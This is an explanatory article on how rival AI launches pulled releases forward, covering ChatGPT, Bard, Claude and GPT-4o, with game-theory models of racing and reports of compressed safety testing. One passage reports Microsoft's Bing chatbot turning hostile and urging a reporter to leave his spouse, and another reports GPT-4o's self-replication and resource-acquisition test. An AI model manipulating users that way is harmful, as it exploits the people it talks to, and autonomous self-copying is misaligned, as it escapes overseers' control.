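# Rival launches that pulled frontier AI releases forward

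## What it means for a rival to pull a release forward

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Since late 2022, these companies and their competitors have several times released a model, or revealed what one could do, within days or weeks of a rival's launch. Sometimes the rival's launch made the second company act sooner, and sometimes the second company had settled its date well before the rival moved. Commentators tend to describe both as a race in which each launch forces the next. The distinction matters because people outside these companies learn what a model can do mostly when the company releases it. An earlier release gives them that knowledge sooner, but the company may not finish testing that it would otherwise have completed.

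### From trained model to public release

The company that trains a model uses it before releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The model already does real work at this stage, and staff may use versions with weaker safeguards than any customer will see, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with every request. This period can last months. According to Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the first and largest phase of training) about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. More recently, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of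 it, as Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*.

An announcement reveals that a system exists but does little else. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks releases from fully closed to fully open, and classes some announced systems, such as Google's image generator Imagen, as fully closed. The company chooses which outputs to show and may pick flattering ones. In a demonstration, the company shows the system working, often live, but still picks the tasks. Either an announcement or a demonstration can come weeks before the general public can use the product, as with Google's chatbot Bard in February 2023.

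In a restricted release, the company gives access only to organisations or people it has approved. A model reaches general availability when any customer or member of the public can use it through a website, an app or an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model. With the release, the company usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's safety tests, limits and safeguards. The tests often include red teaming, in which people try to make the model behave harmfully or fail. A few companies go further and publish open weights, so that anyone can download the model. Solaiman distinguishes this from full openness, which would include the training data and everything else needed to rebuild the system.

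Few models pass through every stage, and the order varies. OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Stability AI meant to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

### Measuring the pull-forward

The pull-forward is how much earlier a release happened than it would have if the rival had not acted. Nobody can observe the date on which it would otherwise have happened, but outsiders can often put bounds on it. If the company fixed its date before the rival acted and kept to it, the pull-forward is zero, however close together the launches were. If the company released ahead of plan, the pull-forward is at most the gap between the actual release and the latest credible date in the company's plans as they stood before the rival acted.

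Suppose that a company, Alder, tells its customers on 12 January that its next model will arrive in the second half of March. A competitor, Birch, launches a similar model on 3 March, and Alder makes its own generally available on 10 March. The last planned date was 31 March, so the pull-forward is at most 21 days. The earliest planned date was 16 March, so Alder released at least 6 days ahead of its plan. But the minimum pull-forward is zero until some evidence connects the change to Birch, because Alder may have finished testing early and would have released on 10 March anyway. Now suppose that a lawsuit reveals an Alder email of 20 February setting the launch for 10 March. The pull-forward is then zero, because Alder changed its plan before Birch launched. If the email had named 24 March instead, the maximum would drop from 21 days to 14.

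The maximum of 21 days assumes that Alder would have kept its promise to release by 31 March. If it would have missed that date, the true pull-forward could be longer. Buck and Anders report that some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about competitors, so a date counts as fixed "before the rival acted" only if the company chose it before hearing of the rival's plans. If Alder knew in mid-February what Birch was preparing, the email of 20 February is much weaker evidence. The number can also be negative, since a company that finds its model outclassed may delay the release to improve it.

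A rival can pull forward each stage of a release separately. Alder could have announced its model on 4 March and still opened it to customers on 31 March, in which case Birch may have pulled forward only the announcement.

A company cannot release an unfinished model, so a rival's launch can remove only the time a finished model would otherwise have spent waiting. That wait was long for GPT-4. Buck and Anders think that companies now deploy models fairly soon after training and evaluation, largely because of competition, so a rival's launch now has less waiting time to remove. They expect this could reverse if one company got clearly ahead and felt less pressure to release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, argues that companies may even cut back external releases to gain a competitive advantage.

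### What outsiders can learn

The value of releasing a model a week earlier depends on what the release lets outsiders do. At the least, they learn that a capability exists. If they can use the model, they can try it on tasks the company did not choose. If the company documents its tests and methods, they can judge how well it looked for problems. If they can access the weights or the raw chain of thought (the unedited text a reasoning model writes while working toward an answer), they can inspect the model more directly.

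A release often brings some of these kinds of exposure without the others. An announcement supplies only the first. General availability lets people try the model, which leads to user reports, researchers' analyses and press coverage that internal use never generates, as Kwon and Casper point out. But a company may release a public chatbot with little documentation, and it may replace the raw chain of thought with a reasoning summary, which is rewritten and filtered. Even open weights may be of little use to a person without the hardware to run them. *Beyond Release* (2025) draws the general distinction between whether a component is available and whether people have the resources and skill to use it.

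Inspection can also happen without a public release. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The public mostly inspects older capabilities. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

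### Why a company answers a launch at all

Economists who study product preannouncement have an explanation for why a company might announce a model before it is ready. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied goods that are worth more to each user when more people use compatible ones. The installed base of users for such a good can keep out a better newcomer, and they found that announcing the newcomer early can be critical to its success.

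Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects*, model a simple case with two customers who arrive one after the other. An old product is already on sale, and a firm will release a new one when the second customer arrives. The new product is better by an amount *v*, but each customer gains a larger amount *d* from using the same product as the other. If the first customer buys the old product, the second does too, because matching is worth more than the improvement, and nobody buys the new one. If the first customer waits, the firm sells to both at a price of *v*, so it has reason to persuade the first customer to wait.

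The same logic gives firms a reason to exaggerate. Farrell and Saloner considered only truthful announcements, but Levy's *Vaporware* (1996) dropped that restriction. In Levy's model, customers flock to the upgrading firm one period before its upgrade is due and pay a price above cost, so a firm with a late upgrade profits by claiming an early date for as long as customers believe it. Choi and colleagues show that customers learn nothing from a firm that makes only one announcement, because every firm wants them to wait. When announcements are repeated, the firms with the strongest research have the most to lose from a lie, so some of what they promise becomes credible. In Bayus, Jain and Rao's (2001) model, as Choi and colleagues describe it, a firm instead uses a deliberately false announcement to deter competitors from developing rival products.

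There is some evidence that announcements change what people buy. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Dranove and Gandal, which found that the announcement of DIVX, a competing home-video disc format, slowed the adoption of DVD.

The theory fits AI only loosely, though. Choi and colleagues assume that a customer who buys today cannot switch later, but a person who pays monthly for a chatbot can leave next month. The assumption is more realistic for a business that has built its software around one company's model. The theory also explains early announcements much better than early releases, since an announcement takes little effort and a release needs a working product. If the theory is right, a rival's launch should pull announcements and demonstrations forward more than general availability.

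### When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

Preannouncement theory concerns customers, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how competitors use information about one another when hurrying is dangerous. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

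The model's equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing its safety level alone, depends on what the teams know about capabilities. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the model gives no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is one in three when each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% when both capabilities are public. In the public case, a leader with a lead of Δ over the second team chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes almost no precautions in a close race. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, however, when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. The risk when no team knows any capability is never higher than in the other two cases.

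A launch provides this kind of information because it shows every competitor roughly how far ahead or behind they are. In the model, a small gap creates pressure to cut precautions, and for a company with a nearly finished product, the obvious one to cut is the remaining testing. However, the model contains no release dates, and its teams decide only once and compete for a single prize.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information, using a model in which two firms watch and respond to each other over time. Each chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Mutual restraint can hold if each firm expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees a breach. But if progress stays hidden for a time *L* before deployment, a cheating firm can build a lead of *L*(1 −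 *g*) before its rival notices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Which view applies depends on whether the firms are already holding back. If they are, openness lets each check on the other, but otherwise it mainly shows each how close the race is. Most launches since 2022 look more like the case without restraint.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that people react to a rival's haste. Paired players chose each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which paid more but added to the player's risk of a setback. The preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and the players' own attitudes to it, were not supported. In a later exploratory analysis, players chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so (p = 0.002 in the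 fullest regression). The evidence for an effect of falling behind was weaker (p = 0.048, and not significant when first-round choices were left out). The experiment was a game between individuals, and a company's launch decision involves many more people.

### Evidence that a date moved

Researchers can use public sources to find the cause of a release date, but their answers tend to be tentative. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 68 cases in which companies had delayed or withheld a model in those markets, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. A rival's influence is harder to trace than regulation, because regulators publish rules and decisions, while a company that hurries a launch because of a competitor may leave no public trace.

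The best evidence of when a company planned to release is a date it published before it could have known of the rival's move, because nobody can revise that date afterwards. But Bayus, Jain and Rao found that 47% of 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 ran more than three months late. A vague promise such as "in the coming weeks" also leaves a wide range of estimates for how far the release was pulled forward. The company may also have picked the date to keep customers from going to a competitor.

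Court filings come next, and can contain emails and launch plans that staff wrote at the time without expecting them to be published. But each side selects the documents that help its case, and a date in one email may be one of several the company was considering. Filings also tend to appear long after the launch, and only when someone has sued over a related matter.

Executives know why they chose a release date, which makes their statements valuable, but they also have reasons to slant their account. Admitting that a launch was rushed invites questions about testing, while describing it as a fast and determined response may please investors and staff. A remark made before the outcome was clear deserves more weight than a recollection from years later.

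Anonymous reports rank lower, although they are sometimes the only source for a company's original target date. The informant may have seen only part of the plan. Buck and Anders note that AI companies compartmentalize some information, and that even a technical employee does not know everything the chief executive knows. Several news stories can also rely on the same informant, which makes one person's impression look like wide agreement.

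Closeness in time is the weakest evidence that one launch pulled another forward. GovAI's data cover 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, or nearly one a week, so some launches will coincide by chance. Two companies may also be aiming for the same conference. Even when one launch did affect the timing of another, the order of the dates does not show which one was moved, because the company that launched first may have hurried after hearing that the second was about to launch.

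## ChatGPT and Google's Bard, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google and Anthropic had each already built a chatbot and decided not to offer it to the public, but both began releasing theirs within four months of ChatGPT's launch. This is the best-known case of a launch that hurried competitors. OpenAI may have been hurrying too, since people familiar with the matter later described a rush to release ChatGPT ahead of Anthropic.

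### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back

Google announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in 2021. It warned then that people could misuse the model and that LaMDA might amplify biased, hateful or misleading information, according to O'Brien (2023) in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*. LaMDA became famous in June 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that it was sentient. Fortune (2022) reported that Google fired him the next month for violating its security policies. Google gave a few outsiders access to the model. It invited the novelist Robin Sloan and several other writers to try a writing assistant derived from LaMDA, and it offered a constrained version through an experimental app called AI Test Kitchen.

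About four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company did not want people to "produce stuff en masse without any controls", at least "not at this stage". He thought it would be irresponsible for Google to be the company driving that. This is the most useful statement of Google's reasons for caution because Google did not yet have a rival's success to explain away.

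After the launch, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the company had much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers than a small startup and so moved more conservatively, according to CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in an April 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint that in 2022 Google had no version of LaMDA fully trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve its behaviour. He said the version he saw was too toxic to release.

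Google also had a commercial reason to hesitate. It earned more than 80% of its revenue from digital advertising, and a person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an ad. Grant and Metz wrote in the New York Times in December 2022 that this might make Google reluctant to replace search with a chatbot even if it solved the problems of accuracy and toxicity.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but decided to use it for safety research rather than release it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so it generally did not publish its capabilities research and was careful even about demonstrations. By 8 March 2023, when the essay appeared, the company had begun deploying Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude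 and the best public models had narrowed.

If that explanation is right, ChatGPT probably also pulled Claude's release forward by removing Anthropic's reason to wait. It is hard to say by how much, because the essay doesn't give the date Anthropic would otherwise have released the model. Anthropic also wrote its account after the fact, when it had an interest in presenting the delay as a matter of principle.

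### Rumours of Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

The most detailed account of OpenAI's decision is a June 2026 Reuters article, reprinted by Inside Retail. In 2022 some OpenAI staff were working on a "super-assistant", while John Schulman, a co-founder, was separately building a chat interface. Officials considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Then in mid-November 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive, heard rumours about Anthropic's chatbot. He told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, and one person recalled suddenly having two weeks to ship it.

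OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after it launched ChatGPT. If it had held ChatGPT back until then, the launch would have come about three and a half months later. That is a long time compared with the two weeks OpenAI apparently spent getting the product ready, which it could do so quickly because it already had most of the parts.

The Reuters account is uncertain because it relies on four unnamed people who spoke more than three years after the event. Named OpenAI staff support part of it. In Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), they recall debating the timing, and some wanted to wait because GPT-4 was already in development. That makes the March plan more believable, but it does not show that Anthropic was the reason for dropping it.

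A commenter on the forum LessWrong had also guessed, in response to *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but gave this only about a 30% chance. As a guess, it adds little to the Reuters account.

OpenAI had also only considered a March 2023 launch, and might have missed that date or chosen something else. Willison (2025) recalls a February 2023 Forbes report that OpenAI nearly did not release ChatGPT at all. Forbes quoted the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that none of the staff were very enamoured of it. Staff had discussed building a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding instead. They were also mindful of Galactica, a model that Facebook had just taken offline after it generated false research. The release could therefore have been pulled forward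 by much more than 121 days, or by close to zero if OpenAI would have decided on a November launch anyway.

OpenAI expected little from the release. Altman called it "an early demo", and many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened, according to a press account that Willison quotes. Some of those who did know bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

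If the Reuters account is correct, Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private did not prevent the race it was trying to avoid, because a rumour alone led OpenAI to release ChatGPT. The public learned about chatbots from ChatGPT while Anthropic was still studying Claude.

### Google's code red

Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that includes Dean, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch to review the company's AI plans. The New York Times saw a slide presentation about those plans. Its January 2023 report, which Deccan Herald reprinted, listed several products expected at Google's annual conference in May, including an image generator and a third version of AI Test Kitchen, but no chatbot for the general public.

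In December Google's management declared a "code red", an internal order to move staff onto an urgent response to a competitor. Grant and Metz reported, based on an internal memo and audio recording, that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups. Google reassigned teams in research, trust and safety, and other departments to develop and release AI products until the May conference. It also called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who approved plans to add more chatbot features to the search engine. Altman sent his own code red memo in December 2025, when Google was gaining ground (Fortune, 2025).

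Pichai later denied issuing a code red. In a March 2023 interview for the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), he said he had asked teams to move with urgency and that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase. The disagreement is mostly about the label, since in both accounts Google changed its priorities because of the new interest in chatbots.

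The best evidence that ChatGPT changed the schedule for Google's own chatbot is an internal memo, written at the time, that CNBC saw and reported on 31 January. According to the memo, Google had asked the LaMDA team to prioritise a response "as a result of ChatGPT", and in the short term this work took precedence over other projects.

By then Google was testing Apprentice Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, and had been asking more employees to try it in the preceding weeks. Staff also compared a test version of LaMDA with ChatGPT. LaMDA solved a riddle about a room full of new parents that ChatGPT got wrong, but according to one note, ChatGPT's answers in a coding interview would have got it hired as a level 3 engineer. LaMDA could therefore compete with ChatGPT on some questions, which fits Pichai's claim that Google was not starting from nothing.

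### The announcement of 6 February 2023

Pichai told investors at the start of February that Google would release its latest AI technology "very soon". On 6 February he announced Bard in a blog post. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that only "trusted testers" could use it at first and that the public would get access "in the coming weeks".

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, held an event the next day to announce a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said around this time that he wanted to make Google come out and dance. The Chinese search company Baidu also announced on 7 February that its own chatbot, ERNIE Bot, was making progress.

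Microsoft could hardly have moved Google's 6 February announcement by more than a few weeks, since Google had been testing Apprentice Bard for weeks and had promised investors something soon. Google had already begun the larger effort in response to ChatGPT. *Google was hesitant* (D'Cruze, 2023) suggests that Google rushed the announcement to get ahead of Microsoft. Google could have anticipated the Bing launch, because the press had reported in January that Microsoft was working on it, but the evidence for this motive is mainly the closeness of the dates.

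The launch took the form that Farrell and Saloner's theory of preannouncement would predict. Google had a large installed base of search users, and many of them were trying a competitor's product. Announcing Bard let Google tell these users, before it had a chatbot ready for them, that it would soon have one too.

Google's promotional material for Bard included an answer crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first image of a planet outside the solar system. An astrophysicist pointed out on Twitter on 7 February that this was wrong. The next day Google streamed an event at which many people expected a limited public release, but executives repeated that Bard was experimental and that a wider launch would come in the following weeks. By the close of trading, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen by 9% and lost $100 billion in market value, according to VKTR. Investors had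 just watched an event with no new product, a day after Microsoft had shown one, so the wrong answer, which usually gets the blame, may not have been the only cause of the fall.

Employees were just as unhappy, posting memes criticising Pichai on an internal site and describing the announcement as "botched" and "un-Googley". A few days later John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told a venture capital summit that Google had hesitated to turn Bard into a product because it did not think Bard was ready. He said Bard was still giving wrong answers and generative AI was one to two years away from being truly useful to the broader public.

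### The risk review of March 2023

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. The main source on what happened inside the company before then is a Bloomberg investigation, which drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. It appeared in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

Google scores products on their readiness in several categories. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Engineers would still have to reach 100% on child safety. She suggested that 80% or 85%, rather than 99%, might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. The employees also said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called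 it an "experiment".

Before Bard launched, one employee who tried it reported that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed. At a staff meeting in early March, another employee asked why search should be the first big application of language models when they were not good at sticking to facts. Fortune (2023) reported that a product lead replied, "Bard is not search."

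In March, members of Gennai's team warned in a risk evaluation that Bard might do harm and was not ready to launch. Gennai overruled them, according to Bloomberg's sources, and Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards.

Gennai disputed this, telling Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged that a "limited experimental launch" was appropriate with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A Google spokesperson said that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees also thought that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

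A former high-level employee later gave a harsher account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, alleging that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses before sending them to superiors. This person may have been one of Bloomberg's sources, so it is unclear how much the second account adds to Bloomberg's reporting.

Neither Gennai nor Google denied that the reviewers had advised against the launch, and Gennai confirmed that senior leaders went ahead after seeing an analysis that she had changed. The dispute is over whether her changes weakened the warning, and only the documents could settle that. Google might have overruled its reviewers even without ChatGPT. But Gennai linked the lower standards to the pace of releases, which had changed because of ChatGPT.

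People disagreed about whether companies were wrong to hurry. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved. Pichai, who had more reason than most to resent OpenAI's timing, told Hard Fork that he did not think it had been reckless. He found it reasonable to argue that an earlier release gives society more time to understand and adapt to the technology. That argument is weaker for Bard, which showed people little that was new.

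### How far ChatGPT moved Bard

Bard reached the public 111 days after ChatGPT. The memo about the LaMDA team leaves little doubt that ChatGPT made Google act sooner. Estimating how much sooner requires a date on which Google would otherwise have launched, and all four candidate dates have problems.

The press had speculated about a launch in May, presumably at Google's conference on 10 May. But ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* notes that nobody outside the company knew whether Google had brought Bard forward from an earlier timeline. Even if Google did plan a May launch, it may have chosen that date only after seeing ChatGPT. In that case, the date would show only how much Google accelerated in early 2023, not any acceleration in December.

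Pichai has offered two estimates of his own. In October 2025 he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", as NDTV reported in *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. If he was counting from ChatGPT's launch, that means between the end of February and the end of May 2023, roughly when Bard came out anyway. In the Cheeky Pint interview six months later, he said that Google "probably shipped that nine months later or something like that". He seems to have been describing what would have happened without ChatGPT, but it is unclear when the nine months start. Counting from ChatGPT's launch gives the end of August 2023. Counting from Google's conference in May 2022, where it presented AI Test Kitchen, gives February 2023, which would mean that ChatGPT did not pull the launch forward.

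Hennessy's estimate of one to two years was for when the technology would be useful. Waiting that long would have put the launch in 2024 or early 2025, but he did not say that Google would have waited.

| Basis for the estimate | When Google would have opened Bard | Pull-forward |
|---|---|---|
| Press speculation, as in ITPro | 10 May 2023 | 50 days |
| Pichai in 2025, in NDTV, counting from ChatGPT | End of February to end of May 2023 | None to about 10 weeks |
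| Pichai in 2026, on Cheeky Pint, counting from ChatGPT | End of August 2023 | About 5 months |
| Hennessy in 2023, in D'Cruze, if Google had waited for broad usefulness | February 2024 to February 2025 | 11 to 23 months |

Pichai's shorter estimate is the least convincing of these. He gave it almost three years later, and a chief executive who had lost the lead would naturally prefer to remember being only a few months behind. It is also hard to reconcile with Google's statements and plans at the time. Ghahramani ruled out a general release in November 2022, and in the plans the council reviewed in December, the main way for outsiders to try the company's chatbots in May was apparently another version of AI Test Kitchen, a limited trial. Many of those plans probably predated ChatGPT, so without it Google might well have offered only another limited trial by May.

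ChatGPT's launch most likely pulled Bard's public release forward by between seven weeks and five months, and quite possibly by longer. Google announced Bard on 6 February, 93 days before its May conference. If Google would otherwise have waited until the conference for both, it brought the announcement forward by about six weeks more than public access.

### What Bard and Bing showed the public

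Google did not use its best model for Bard. Pichai told Hard Fork that it ran on a "lightweight and efficient version" of LaMDA, and compared it to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. He promised to upgrade Bard within days to some of Google's more capable PaLM models. He said he had not wanted to release a more capable model before Google could be sure of handling it well. The Decoder points out that cost mattered too, because a small model is cheaper to run when it may have to answer hundreds of millions of queries a day.

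The public got Bard earlier but learned little about how far Google's research had come. Most users who compared Bard with OpenAI's products preferred OpenAI's, and anyone judging Google by Bard alone would have thought the company was further behind than it was.

People could at least test Bard on questions that Google had not picked and check its answers. Anyone could now see that Bard made things up, which Google's staff already knew. Its answers could be wrong even when Google asked the question. In CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, James Manyika, a Google executive, asked Bard about inflation, and it wrote an essay and recommended five books. The journalists checked a few days later and found that none of the books existed.

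Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not name publicly until 14 March, five weeks after the Bing event. Microsoft admitted users from a waiting list, and they soon published conversations in which the chatbot turned hostile or strange. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* recalls the most famous one, in which the chatbot told a New York Times reporter to leave his spouse and spend his life with it instead. The reporter was Kevin Roose, who interviewed Pichai for Hard Fork the following month.

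In this case outsiders could try the model before they could read about it, because OpenAI published GPT-4's system card only when it named the model in March. For five weeks users found faults in the model without an official list of known problems to compare them with. They also could not tell how much of the behaviour came from OpenAI's model and how much from Microsoft's additions. Still, they learned that a leading company could release a chatbot that behaved like this in long conversations, which no demonstration would have taught them.

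It is less clear that a rival hurried Microsoft's launch of Bing. Microsoft wanted to take search customers from Google, and Nadella was openly trying to provoke a response, but neither those aims nor the evidence about Bard shows that Google made Microsoft launch sooner.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

Competition could also make a company disclose less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which gives the model's scores on many exams and benchmarks and includes the system card. The report omits the model's size and architecture, the hardware and amount of computing power OpenAI used, how it assembled the training data, and the training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons.

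OpenAI had previously disclosed more about its models. In its 2020 paper introducing GPT-3, it gave the number of parameters, 175 billion, and described the architecture and training datasets. Other researchers could use these details to estimate what it would take to build a similar model.

OpenAI did not say whether competition or safety mattered more in its decision to withhold details. Withholding the training method served both purposes, since a description would have helped Google catch up and would equally have helped a group that cared less about safety. Competition is the more natural explanation for withholding the model's size, which is of little use to someone who wants to misuse the model but of considerable use to a competitor deciding how much to spend on its own. OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh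 competition and safety against the scientific value of being more open.

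## GPT-4o and Google I/O, 2024

On 15 February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5, a model that could take in about an hour of video at once. Within hours OpenAI previewed Sora, which generates video from a written description. Google let a limited group of developers and business customers try Gemini 1.5 that day. OpenAI gave only red teamers and a few artists, designers and film-makers access to Sora, and did not release it to the public until 9 December, 298 days later.

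OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have shown Sora, so the main evidence that Google hurried the announcement is how close together the two companies' announcements came. Three months later, OpenAI announced another model, GPT-4o, the day before Google's annual developer conference. There is much more evidence about the timing of this announcement, and this time OpenAI released part of what it showed.

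### The two demonstrations

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a live-streamed event on Monday 13 May. The "o" stands for "omni", because a single neural network handles text, images and sound. ChatGPT's existing voice mode used one model to transcribe speech, another to answer and a third to read the answer aloud, which added delay and lost the speaker's tone. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as long as a person takes in conversation.

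Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, led the 26-minute demonstration. Palazzolo and Huang wrote in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’* that it might have stolen "some thunder" from Google. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* that the audio frequently cut out, and that the model made a flirtatious-sounding remark about a researcher's outfit after coaching him through an algebra problem.

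Some paying customers began to get the text and image features that day. OpenAI promised them the new voice mode "in the coming weeks". Murati said the company would release GPT-4o gradually to prevent abuse, according to Good Morning America.

Google's I/O conference opened the next morning. Google showed Project Astra, an experimental assistant that answers spoken questions about what a phone's camera can see. In a recorded video, a woman walked around an office pointing her phone at things, and Astra told her where she had left her glasses. Google said it would bring some of these abilities to its Gemini app later in the year. It had announced the date of I/O in March, so OpenAI's launch is very unlikely to have brought the Astra demonstration forward.

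### One week for the catastrophic-risk tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a policy for identifying catastrophic risks before release. Under this policy, staff rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI may release a model only if every rating is medium or below once its safeguards are in place.

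In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had compressed these tests into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

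A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken a week. He said that was enough time to complete them, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the company was rethinking its approach. He had realised in April that time would be tight, and had agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities so that it could start testing as soon as it had the final model.

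Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, told the Post that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she recognised that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and that it would allow more time in future. (Testing times nevertheless got shorter in 2025.)

The fallback plan makes the party invitations look less reckless, since OpenAI had a tested version it could release whatever the final tests showed. But it also shows how firmly the company had fixed the date, because a bad result would have led it to launch a different model, probably on the same day.

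Most of the results were far from alarming. OpenAI gave the final model 172 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, and it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials of a test in which it had to copy itself and acquire resources without help. A hurried test can miss abilities that take time to draw out, but scores this low left a wide margin for error.

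GPT-4o came closer to the release limit on persuasion. OpenAI compared its articles with those of professional writers by how much each changed people's political opinions. The model's articles were no more persuasive overall but did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, which put it just inside the medium category. The rating would have had to reach "high" to block the release.

Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns that it was too risky and needed more testing. OpenAI replied that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

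### Why OpenAI chose 13 May

Google had published the date of its conference two months in advance, so OpenAI could schedule its demonstration for the day before without inside information. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives wanted to show GPT-4o before I/O and draw attention away from their larger rival. Fortune (2024) also described the demonstration as timed to upstage Google. The Post, which gave the fullest account of the testing, attributed the deadline to OpenAI's leaders without mentioning Google.

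If, as the Post reported, the preparedness team was already worried about the schedule in April, OpenAI had probably settled on a May launch at least two weeks in advance. By then it also had a version of the model that worked well. Metz and Ghaffary describe a mysterious chatbot that appeared on a benchmarking website in the weeks before the launch and seemed to rival GPT-4. OpenAI confirmed on 13 May that this was a version of GPT-4o.

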